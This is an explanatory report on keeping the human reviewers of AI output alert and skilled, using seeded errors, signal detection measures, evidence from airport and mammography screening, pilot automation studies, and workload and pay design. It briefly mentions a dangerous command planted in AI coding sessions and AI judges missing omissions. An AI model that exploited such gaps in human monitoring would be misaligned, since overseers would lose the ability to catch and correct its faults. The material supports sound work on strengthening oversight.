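OpenAI could count the bugs its reviewers caught because other contractors had inserted them and recorded where they were. Most overseers have no such record and never learn whether they were right. An employer can create one by mixing items with known answers into the ordinary queue. Airports do this with fake weapons, and breast-screening programmes test their readers on old cases. In laboratory searches, such items helped people find more of the rare real targets. In some experiments, though, people were just flagging more of everything, and they got no better at finding a kind of target that the test items left out.

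### From planting a fault to adjusting the training

Suppose a law firm has an AI system draft supply contracts and a reviewer check them. A senior lawyer takes a draft that two colleagues have found sound and creates a "seeded error" by changing one number so that two notice deadlines conflict. The altered draft goes into the reviewer's queue looking like any other. The reviewer gives a verdict, points to any fault and states how sure they are. The software then reveals the answer and withdraws the draft so that it doesn't reach a client or the AI system's training data. After some months, the firm may find that the reviewer catches wrong prices but misses conflicting deadlines, and can arrange practice in spotting those conflicts.

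The firm should also test reviewers on the unaltered draft, because if every test item contains a fault, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The firm can't measure false alarms on ordinary drafts, because a rejected draft may really be faulty. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) therefore pairs each altered case with an otherwise identical sound one. In a small demonstration with chemistry results, ChatGPT noticed three of five planted faults when asked only to evaluate the work, and it also raised speculative doubts about the sound version. Matched cases would work for people too, as long as nobody sees both versions close together.

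When nobody can certify that a whole item is sound, experts can check a sample of the objections raised. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method alongside planted mistakes to test an AI checker of scientific papers. The checker found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 objections it raised to other papers.

### Telling skill from readiness to flag

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they flag. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with yes-or-no judgments, combines them into a measure of how well the person tells faulty items from sound ones:

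d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who flags faulty and sound items equally often has a d′ of 0. The theory separates d′ from the criterion, which is how much evidence a person wants before flagging an item.

Suppose the contract reviewer goes through a training programme. Before it, d′ is 0.842 − (−1.282), or about 2.12. Afterwards it is 1.282 − (−0.674), or about 1.96.

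| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts flagged | 80% | 90% |
| Sound drafts flagged | 10% | 25% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Faults caught in 1,000 drafts, 10 of them faulty | 8 | 9 |
| False alarms in the same 1,000 drafts | 99 | about 248 |

The reviewer now flags more contracts but is no better at telling bad ones from sound ones. The change might still be worthwhile. An airport would search 150 more bags to find one more bomb, while a law firm may not want to reread 150 sound contracts to catch one more bad one. But the firm could have got the same result by asking the reviewer to be stricter, so it shouldn't count the higher hit rate as a gain in skill.

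### Why people miss rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people doing a search task missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Experienced professionals show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammogram readers look at the same cancers twice, once among ordinary clinical cases and once in a session where cancers were common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

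How often people spot a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

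If the effect carries over to AI oversight, each improvement in a model will make its remaining faults easier to miss. That is plausible but uncertain, because these experiments used pictures that people could search in seconds, which is different from reading a contract or a program.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students labelled pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

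People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity shifted this evidence threshold (the criterion) by 1.80 standard deviations and had no significant effect on the ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Shifts were larger in the smaller studies, so the true average is probably lower. Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to it.

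In the meta-analysis, the criterion shifted further in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which encourages people to expect nothing. A firm that paid experts to check every real verdict might therefore make its reviewers less alert. The skill equation given earlier leaves out this risk because it treats all feedback as helpful.

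Withholding feedback can cause the opposite problem. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people expanded it to include milder cases. People who rate a steadily improving model might start to reject answers they would once have accepted, and the developer would see the same rate of bad answers even though the model had improved.

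### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes that remedy. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, in which half the images contained a target and people got feedback. People then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones.

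But they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. In two later studies, with professional baggage screeners and with specialists who look for cervical cancer, bursts improved d′ as well. A burst's effect wears off within a few dozen items, which suggests that bursts mostly change what people expect to find. An employer would have to keep repeating the bursts, or spread the test items through the day.

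Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Students detected more of these Ts when they also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. This was true both when the extra displays came in one block and half of them contained a T, and when they were scattered among the ordinary displays and all of them contained a T. False alarms stayed very rare.

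In later experiments the students looked for either a T or an O. When every test display contained the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve. When 80% of the test displays contained one letter, the hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be due to chance. Much of the benefit probably came from people expecting the target and looking where it was more likely to be, since test displays helped even without feedback. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a seeded deadline conflict every morning may get good at spotting deadline conflicts but still overlook a missing liability clause.

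Test items also take time from real ones. Chen and Howe compared two readers per image with a single reader who spent the time saved on test images. Targets appeared in 4% of the real images, and the test images raised the overall rate to 44%, so about five of every twelve images were tests. In the more realistic of two experiments, the single readers found more targets than the pairs and raised more false alarms, with about the same d′. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics, although they had only seven pairs of readers in each experiment. Using fewer test items would take less time. If 1% of a firm's drafts are faulty, adding 100 seeded errors to every 1,000 drafts raises the rate to about 10% and adds a tenth more work.

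### Fake threats in airport bags

Airports test screeners during their daily work with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns at once that it was fake. Many countries require the system by law. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fakes, and cite figures of 80% to 90% from elsewhere. At many airports, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

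The evidence that the system improves security is encouraging but hard to check, because performance data are classified. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, and in which screeners said it made the work more engaging. The 88% cannot be taken as the hit rate on real weapons, partly because the fakes make threats more common. Since the official score counts only hits, a screener could also raise it by stopping more bags.

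Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the fake images, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

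### Test sets for mammogram readers

Breast screening tests readers on real cases rather than fake ones, separately from their screening work. The British scheme, PERFORMS, began in 1991. According to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023), all UK breast-screening readers must take part, and a set of 60 cases is available twice a year. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a panel of radiologists with over 20 years' experience chooses the cases and uses the biopsy reports to mark each cancer. Researchers now also use the sets to evaluate AI, so they can compare which cancers people and AI miss.

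An Australian programme, BREAST, has released yearly test sets since 2011, each typically containing about 20 cancers and 40 normal cases. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and a clear scan two years later confirms the normal cases, as *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes. Readers mark where they see a cancer and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The test takes about two hours, according to *Radiologist Self-training*, and readers get their results immediately.

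Learning from test sets is much faster than learning from daily work. Breast screening finds roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in rich countries, and *Look how far we have come* notes that an audit can take several years to gather enough cases to judge one reader. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 Australian readers. The median reader screened about 3,800 women a year and detected about 55 cancers per 10,000. That comes to around 21 detected cancers a year, about as many as one test set contains.

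The tests' effect on real screening is less certain. In that study, the median detection rate rose from 55.2 per 10,000 in the two years before a reader's first test to 61.6 in the two years after the test year, but the change could be due to chance. Twenty-eight readers improved and 13 got worse. Those who improved had started lower, so part of the pattern may be ordinary fluctuation. Qenam and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which readers who took the tests improved more than readers who didn't and called back fewer women for further examination. But conscientious readers may be more likely to take an educational test.

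The test scores suggest that the improvers, who went on to find more cancers, were readier to flag but not clearly better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Their median hit rate on the test was 92.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 33.5%, while the other readers had 85% and 17%. Putting these medians into the formula gives a d′ of about 1.87 for the improvers and 1.99 for the others.

Test sets can also make readers more cautious about recalling patients. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to reduce needless recalls, and 409 readers took it. The 317 who also completed the ordinary rounds before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate in the later round.

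A test score probably overstates how well someone reads on an ordinary day. Readers know they are taking a test, and a third of the Australian test cases are cancers. In the study by Evans and colleagues, readers missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common.

An employer could combine the strengths of both systems by placing real faults from past AI output in the overseers' ordinary queue. This would test overseers during their normal work without the unnatural look of the airport fakes.

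### Known faults in AI output

Studies of AI oversight have begun to plant errors, mostly to measure people once. One example is the dangerous command that a vendor slipped into coding sessions for Anthropic. In 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed them caught only about a quarter to a third. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the physicians missed omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas AI judges have particular trouble with omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in scientific papers, and all of them struggled with omissions. If an AI does the first check, an employer might therefore plant more omissions, such as missing clauses and warnings, because these are the faults most likely to reach the human reviewer.

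The best evidence from routine work comes from the second study by Epping and colleagues, on DiagnosUs, a website where people label medical images for AI training. One in five of the unlabelled blood cells was cancerous. The researchers mixed in test images that gave workers feedback, and either one in five or one in two of these showed cancerous cells. Workers who got the higher proportion missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. The platform only had to change its test images to get this effect. But the workers' errors shifted from misses towards false alarms, as in many of the laboratory studies, so this result alone doesn't show that they had become more skilled.

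Regulators could also test overseers with known faults. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias and override bad outputs. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts inspection by checklist, which can confirm that an overseer had training and has a stop button, with an experiment, which can reveal whether the overseer notices a bad output and presses the button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in overseers' training and auditing a sample of the outputs they approved to check whether they are approving them without reading.

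### Measuring whether an overseer has improved

Small tests give very uncertain scores. If a reviewer catches 80% of 50 seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way. With 400 seeded errors it falls to about 4 points. At two a day, a reviewer would need five working weeks to get through 50 and forty to get through 400. A rise from 80% to 90% between two tests of 50 could easily be luck. The margin on d′ is also wide. With 50 faulty and 50 sound items, a d′ of 2.12 is uncertain by about 0.6 either way, far more than the difference between 2.12 and 1.96.

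By pooling a team's results, an employer can get reliable answers about the team sooner than about any one person. The pooled results are enough to compare two ways of arranging the work, but not to rank the staff. In a team of 30 reviewers who all truly catch 80% of faults, about one would score below 70% on a 50-item test by chance.

Calibration, the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy, should be measured separately from accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of 40 verdicts and gets 30 right, and is 60% sure of another 60 and gets 36 right. The reviewer was right on only 75% of the first group, a gap of 15 points, and needs to learn to be less sure of such verdicts. The second group shows no gap. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts, gives an expected calibration error of 6 points.

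Employers can correct workers' poor calibration without teaching them anything. Epping and colleagues had some workers give probabilities, then adjusted these using the test images. As a simplified example, suppose cells that a worker rates 20% likely to be cancerous turn out cancerous 40% of the time. The true odds are 2.67 times the stated ones, so the platform multiplies all the worker's odds by 2.67, and a later rating of 50% becomes 73%. Adjusting the crowd's combined ratings made the labels much more accurate, and AI models trained on those labels gave more reliable probabilities. The adjustment did not make the workers more skilled, so an employer who wants to track learning should keep the raw ratings.

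To measure lasting skill, an employer should retest people several weeks after a block of practice, with new items and no AI help. The retest should also follow a stretch of ordinary work with few seeded errors. Otherwise the score may reflect a temporary expectation that faults are common, which follows a burst of seeded errors and fades within dozens of items.

A test of transfer needs kinds of fault that reviewers didn't see in training. A firm could train its reviewers on deadlines, prices and definitions, and keep liability clauses for the test. The students got no better at finding a letter they hadn't practised, so scores on familiar faults may be a poor guide to scores on unfamiliar ones. Measuring each kind of fault separately makes the sampling problem worse, since 400 seeded errors spread evenly over eight kinds leave only 50 of each.

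### Where test items break down

The most serious weakness is that planted faults may differ from real ones. People tend to plant faults they can think of, and the worst real faults may be ones that nobody has thought of. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* names this as its most important limitation. Its planted errors were spread evenly over several categories, while real errors may cluster in the categories that reviewers find hardest. Reusing faults that caused trouble in the past makes the test more realistic, but leaves out faults that nobody has discovered yet. Planted faults also go out of date, because a new model may stop making the old mistakes and start making others.

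Overseers can also learn to recognize test items. A sentence that a lawyer has edited by hand may stand out in an AI-written contract, much as the fake gun stood out on the purse. Making harmless edits to the sound drafts as well would remove that clue. An employer could occasionally ask reviewers to guess which items were tests, and replace the test items if reviewers guess better than chance.

Each seeded error that a reviewer misses also goes on record as that person's mistake. Airport screeners know that they can be taken off the job for a low score. Reviewers under similar pressure might flag everything doubtful, or spend their effort on spotting the tests. They might also get less from the feedback if they are worried about their standing. A firm could send individual results to a mentor and give managers only the team's figures, and it could step in when someone's results are poor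 over several hundred items. It can also tell reviewers that some items are tests. Chen and Howe told their readers that many images were tests, because they did not think clinics could deceive professionals. The readers still found more targets.

In some fields nobody can say what the right answer is. Later outcomes sometimes settle it, as the two-year scan does in breast screening, but they arrive slowly. Rejected items, such as commands that users refuse, often have no outcome to learn from.

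A faster method is for an employer to have several experts judge each item independently and keep only the items on which they agree. But this removes the hardest cases, so a reviewer who scores well on the test may still be no help with them. For AI answers about mental health, where experts barely agreed, a fair test might have to be limited to plain errors such as a wrong dose or an invented helpline number. The employer could still show reviewers the disputed answers and each expert's reasons, without scoring reviewers on them.

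## Arranging the work so that practice continues

A test may show that a reviewer has stopped noticing conflicting deadlines, but the reviewer will improve only if the working week leaves time for practice. Airlines have faced a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do much of the flying and pilots must take over when something fails. In one simulator study, experienced pilots still handled the controls well without automation but often lost track of what to do next. Hardly anyone has tested which work schedules keep AI overseers skilled, so employers must rely on comparisons with other jobs. By a rough estimate, a modest practice programme would add about a quarter to the time an overseer spends checking.

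### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

The pilots' steering and instrument reading were mostly intact, though a little rusty. Eleven of them practised with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but they nearly always kept on the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. Only two ever practised with both off. Casner and colleagues think practice with the flight director on is probably not enough to keep instrument reading sharp.

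Navigation was much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots made no serious errors. A computer normally stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position. Without it, the pilots had to use radio beacons, which they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Fifteen reached the beacon, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But four failed to make a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after an aborted landing.

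Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after switching off the usual failure warnings. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

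The study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody tested them before they began using automation. But Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern in a 1971 experiment. They trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their grasp of procedures had declined significantly. Like navigating, checking an AI system's work depends much more on thinking than on hand-eye skill.

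Careful monitoring might preserve some of this skill. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps these pilots had stopped following along when the computer navigated, and so had lost the habit of tracking the flight. But they may have made errors only because their minds wandered during the test. If close monitoring did preserve skill, overseers might need less separate practice. However, Casner and colleagues doubt that people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

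### What regulators advise about hand-flying

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warned in 2013 that continuous use of automation could leave pilots slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) urges airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals from time to time. The captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, the traffic, and the crew's tiredness and experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and it suggests no figure.

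European advice is more cautious. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA's non-binding advice to airlines is to assess carefully when pilots may practise manual flying, and to monitor flight data for any increase in deviations.

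Regulators have been firmer about practice in simulators, where mistakes harm nobody. The FAA added several manual exercises to the training that US airlines must provide, including recovery from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Employers of AI overseers could divide practice similarly, using live work for ordinary tasks and past or invented cases for rare and dangerous faults.

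### Regular unaided work

Doing some of the underlying work without AI maintains the knowledge that overseers need to judge independently. Mitchell and colleagues include regular unaided practice in their list of ways to support overseers. They add that without it, an organisation may have nobody left who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

The employer has to remove the help that does the part of the work the overseer needs to practise. A lawyer who drafts a contract by hand while an AI lists the issues to cover is like a pilot who hand-flies with the flight director showing what pitch and bank to hold. The lawyer practises wording but not deciding what the contract needs, and a missing clause is often the most serious fault.

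The main drawback of practising without AI is the time it takes, but the work can also be worse. Detection software helps endoscopists find more adenomas, so a doctor practising without it may miss one that it would have detected. A clinic can avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded cases or record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

Research on skill decay suggests that even occasional practice slows forgetting. But a few cases may not be enough, since the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they still did some procedures without AI each week. One possible reason is that doctors ordinarily get no feedback when they miss something in a procedure done without AI.

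Sánchez proposes that clinics regularly audit how well doctors perform without AI, but notes that nobody knows how often to do it or how small a change an audit could detect. By a rough calculation, a clinic would need about 820 unaided procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the fall seen in Poland. A single clinic could therefore monitor its whole staff over a long period, but not each doctor. Test sets with many known faults would give an answer sooner.

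### Rotation between doing and checking

With rotation, a person spends a block of time doing the whole job and then goes back to checking the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation mainly to prevent fatigue and passive acceptance of what the AI produces. It could also keep overseers' knowledge current. A lawyer who spends a month negotiating contracts will hear which clauses clients now object to, which they may not learn from reading AI drafts.

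The employer must keep enough work for people to do without AI when they rotate, even if AI could do it faster. Colleagues also have to take over unfinished tasks at each rotation.

It's unclear how long the blocks of unaided work should be. The Norwegian endoscopists did about as well as before when they worked entirely unaided for a period, while the Polish ones did worse on unaided procedures scattered among assisted ones. This might mean people need an uninterrupted stretch to get back into the habit of searching for themselves. But the two studies differed in many other ways, and research on memory generally favours practice spread over time. An employer could compare the two schedules by randomly assigning overseers to spend a tenth of their working time unaided, either as one week in ten or as a half-day every week.

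### Who should get the hard cases

Employers often send the hardest cases to their most experienced people. Gaube and colleagues, for example, describe an operator who monitors individual outputs and an expert who reviews the borderline ones. This makes mistakes less likely today, but it gives the most instructive cases to the people who least need the practice. Mitchell and colleagues would assign oversight only to people with the expertise to evaluate the outputs. An employer who strictly followed this advice would have no way to train replacements.

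One solution is to pair a junior with a senior on some hard cases. The junior judges the case and writes down the reasons, and the senior then decides and explains any disagreement. Suppose a hard contract would take the senior 30 minutes alone. If the junior spends 40 minutes on it and the senior needs 10 more to explain, the lesson adds 50 minutes of staff time. A firm could spare that time for a few contracts a week but not for every one.

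Research on tutoring gives some support for pairing juniors with seniors, but nobody seems to have tested it with AI overseers. Juniors do need a second opinion. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A senior's review can therefore also miss errors, so seniors should form their own view before seeing either the AI's answer or the junior's.

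Juniors may differ in which cases they find hardest. Someone who reliably spots conflicting deadlines but struggles with liability needs to review contracts with unusual liability clauses. An employer could use past test results to choose contracts for each junior, though the match would be rough because nobody knows in advance which new drafts are faulty.

Letting overseers choose which cases to check would not necessarily produce the same result. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked student tests that an AI had graded. They often went through every test and found this frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as checking borderline grades or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. People who choose easy cases may stay in the job longer, but they will probably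 learn less.

### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

Overseers also need a reason to look carefully week after week. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors taught, graded exercises and reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. They had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

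The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the reviewing repetitive and doubted that it changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons." Between weeks 5 and 9, the sense of mastery rose for only one tutor and fell for some others.

In week 9 the researchers changed the reviewing software so that tutors could choose conversations by features such as length, share interesting ones with each other, message students and read comments on their own reviews. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. Afterwards, the sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. The tutors particularly liked choosing and sharing conversations, but they still could not tell whether their comments made a difference.

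The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how well they did it. It was small, and the tutors used the new software for only about three weeks. Still, an overseer who doubts that their comments matter has little reason to explain and repair faults, the parts of checking that seem to teach people most. An employer could tell overseers each month which of their corrections had changed the system.

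The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better software could make such conflicts visible but not settle them, so someone responsible for the course must set the standard. Overseers in any field need such a standard before they can use feedback to judge whether they are improving.

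Some tutors valued what they learned from the assistant, and one used the conversations to reflect on their own way of helping students. Faas and colleagues warn that people who learn their standards from an AI system may become less able to judge it independently. Regular unaided work could also help here by giving overseers another source of standards.

### Limits on volume

Limiting how much people review gives them time to explain and repair faults, and may prevent some of the inattention that Anthropic's testers seemed to show late in their sessions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks and dividing long or high-stakes tasks among several people in shifts. They also suggest checking whether overseers start to review faster while approving just as much, which could mean their attention is fading.

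If an employer limits how many outputs each reviewer reads, it must hire more reviewers or leave some outputs unread. A reviewer who reads half as many outputs for twice as long will catch more faults only if the share they catch in each output more than doubles, unless the employer can pick out the riskier outputs for review. A volume limit may let more faults through at first but help later if reviewers become more skilled. The tutors' experience suggests that a light workload does not by itself make checking interesting.

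### Pay that rewards scrutiny

Paying reviewers per item rewards skimming. If a company pays $5 for each output reviewed, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each earns $30 an hour, while one who skims each in two minutes earns $150.

When reviewers are paid per item, penalties for missed seeded errors would have to be very large to remove the incentive to skim. If skimming an output instead of reading it saves eight minutes, a reviewer who values their time at $30 an hour gains $4. If one output in 20 contains a seeded error, which careful readers always catch and skimmers always miss, the company would have to deduct at least $80 per miss, or 16 times the pay for the item, to cancel that gain. Reviewers afraid of the penalty might also flag everything. Hourly pay avoids the problem, as long as a daily target does not reward skimming again.

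Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding good oversight and removing targets that discourage scrutiny. They also advise against letting people give approvals they benefit from. For instance, a developer with a deadline should not be the only person to approve an agent's code.

Good oversight is hard to reward because it is hard to measure. Sánchez points out that a doctor who almost never overrides an AI may be careless or may be working with an accurate system. A bonus for overrides would encourage needless ones. Paying for correct answers did not reduce the bias of the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers; payment gives people a reason to try but doesn't help them see what they are overlooking.

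### Physicians trained to question AI

A course on how AI fails takes less time than regular practice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

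Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

The course may still have helped. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. It also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may come from physicians missing out on correct help rather than being misled by errors. But even after 20 hours of training, physicians did worse when the advice was bad.

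Knowing that models make mistakes may not help a physician much with a particular case. The physician still has to notice that the model's diagnosis does not fit the patient, which takes medical knowledge and the effort to use it. A course can explain why that effort matters, but people probably also need to practice it.

### Tested measures and new proposals

The inventory by Mitchell and colleagues includes both measures that researchers have tested and measures that have only been proposed. It comes from a position paper that reports no tests of its own. The table adds evidence from other studies.

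| Measure in the inventory | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Tested, with mixed results for both accuracy and learning |
| Planting known errors | Tested; people find more, but partly because they flag more |
| Training in critical evaluation | One trial of trained physicians, with no untrained group |
| Regular unaided work | Indirect, from research on how other skills fade |
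| Rotation, breaks and shifts | Based on earlier work; effect on overseers' skill unknown |
| Separating roles and changing incentives | Mostly argument |
| Watching whether overseers ask for more information when stakes rise | New proposal |
| Watching whether the AI's style changes as overseers tire | New proposal |

Both new proposals involve monitoring staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. An overseer who knows that the software counts requests for information can make more requests without reading the replies.

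Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think such measures are unnecessary because users will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that AI is changing too quickly for people to catch up. They also cite users' own accounts of fading attention, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

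That last piece of evidence is weak, because someone who lets a model write may be doing less work at the time. People do adapt in some ways. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues learned when not to trust their assistant, but knowing an assistant's habits is different from being able to do the task.

Others argue that better explanations and records of what agents do will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. No interface can make up for an exhausting shift or an unqualified reviewer. The tutors' experience supports this reply, because better software improved their work but could not decide what the assistant should do. Still, in the nutrition experiments, people learned more from some kinds of AI help than from others. Good tools can therefore build skill if the employer gives people time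 to use them.

Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that such AI depends on future advances, while safety rules already call for oversight. They add that training on human preferences does not solve the problem if the raters are tired or easily impressed.

### What one week of practice would cost

Suppose an overseer checks 200 outputs a week at ten minutes each, which takes about 33 hours. The employer then asks the overseer to do 20 of the 200 tasks without AI and adds ten seeded items with feedback.

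| Work | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking AI outputs | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Doing the task without AI | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Seeded items with feedback | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 210 | | 2,550 |

The week is now 27.5% longer, at 42.5 hours. An overseer whose hours stayed the same would get through only about 157 of the 200 outputs. Unaided work accounts for 400 of the 550 extra minutes, so cutting the unaided tasks from 20 to five would reduce the increase to 12.5%.

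The skill equation given earlier provides a rough estimate of the benefit. Without the programme, an overseer who thinks hard about 30% of outputs and gets feedback on a fifth of those has a resting skill level of 0.30. If the overseer treats the remaining 180 outputs the same way, works hard on all 30 practice items and gets feedback on the ten seeded ones, the resting level rises to about 0.45. If an expert also gives feedback on the 20 unaided tasks, it rises to about 0.62. At ten minutes per task, this feedback would take 200 minutes of the expert's time and bring the total increase to 37.5%. Nobody has tested the equation on overseers, but it suggests that practice without feedback loses much of the possible gain in skill.

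The employer would normally pay for practice time, and might recover the cost from the time AI saves. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. With the same reduction, a clinic that needed 100 hours of reading would need 56, or about 71 after adding 27.5% for practice.

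Many employers will prefer to keep the whole saving rather than spend part of it on practice. Practice costs money now, the benefit may take months to appear, and a trained overseer can leave for a competitor. Freelance raters who are paid only for finished ratings are worse off, because they have to practise in their own time. An AI developer that trains its models on the ratings benefits directly when they improve, so it could pay raters by the hour to practise.

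Regulation can stop competitors from undercutting employers who pay for practice. The FAA requires every US airline to provide manual flying exercises, so none can save money by skipping them.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

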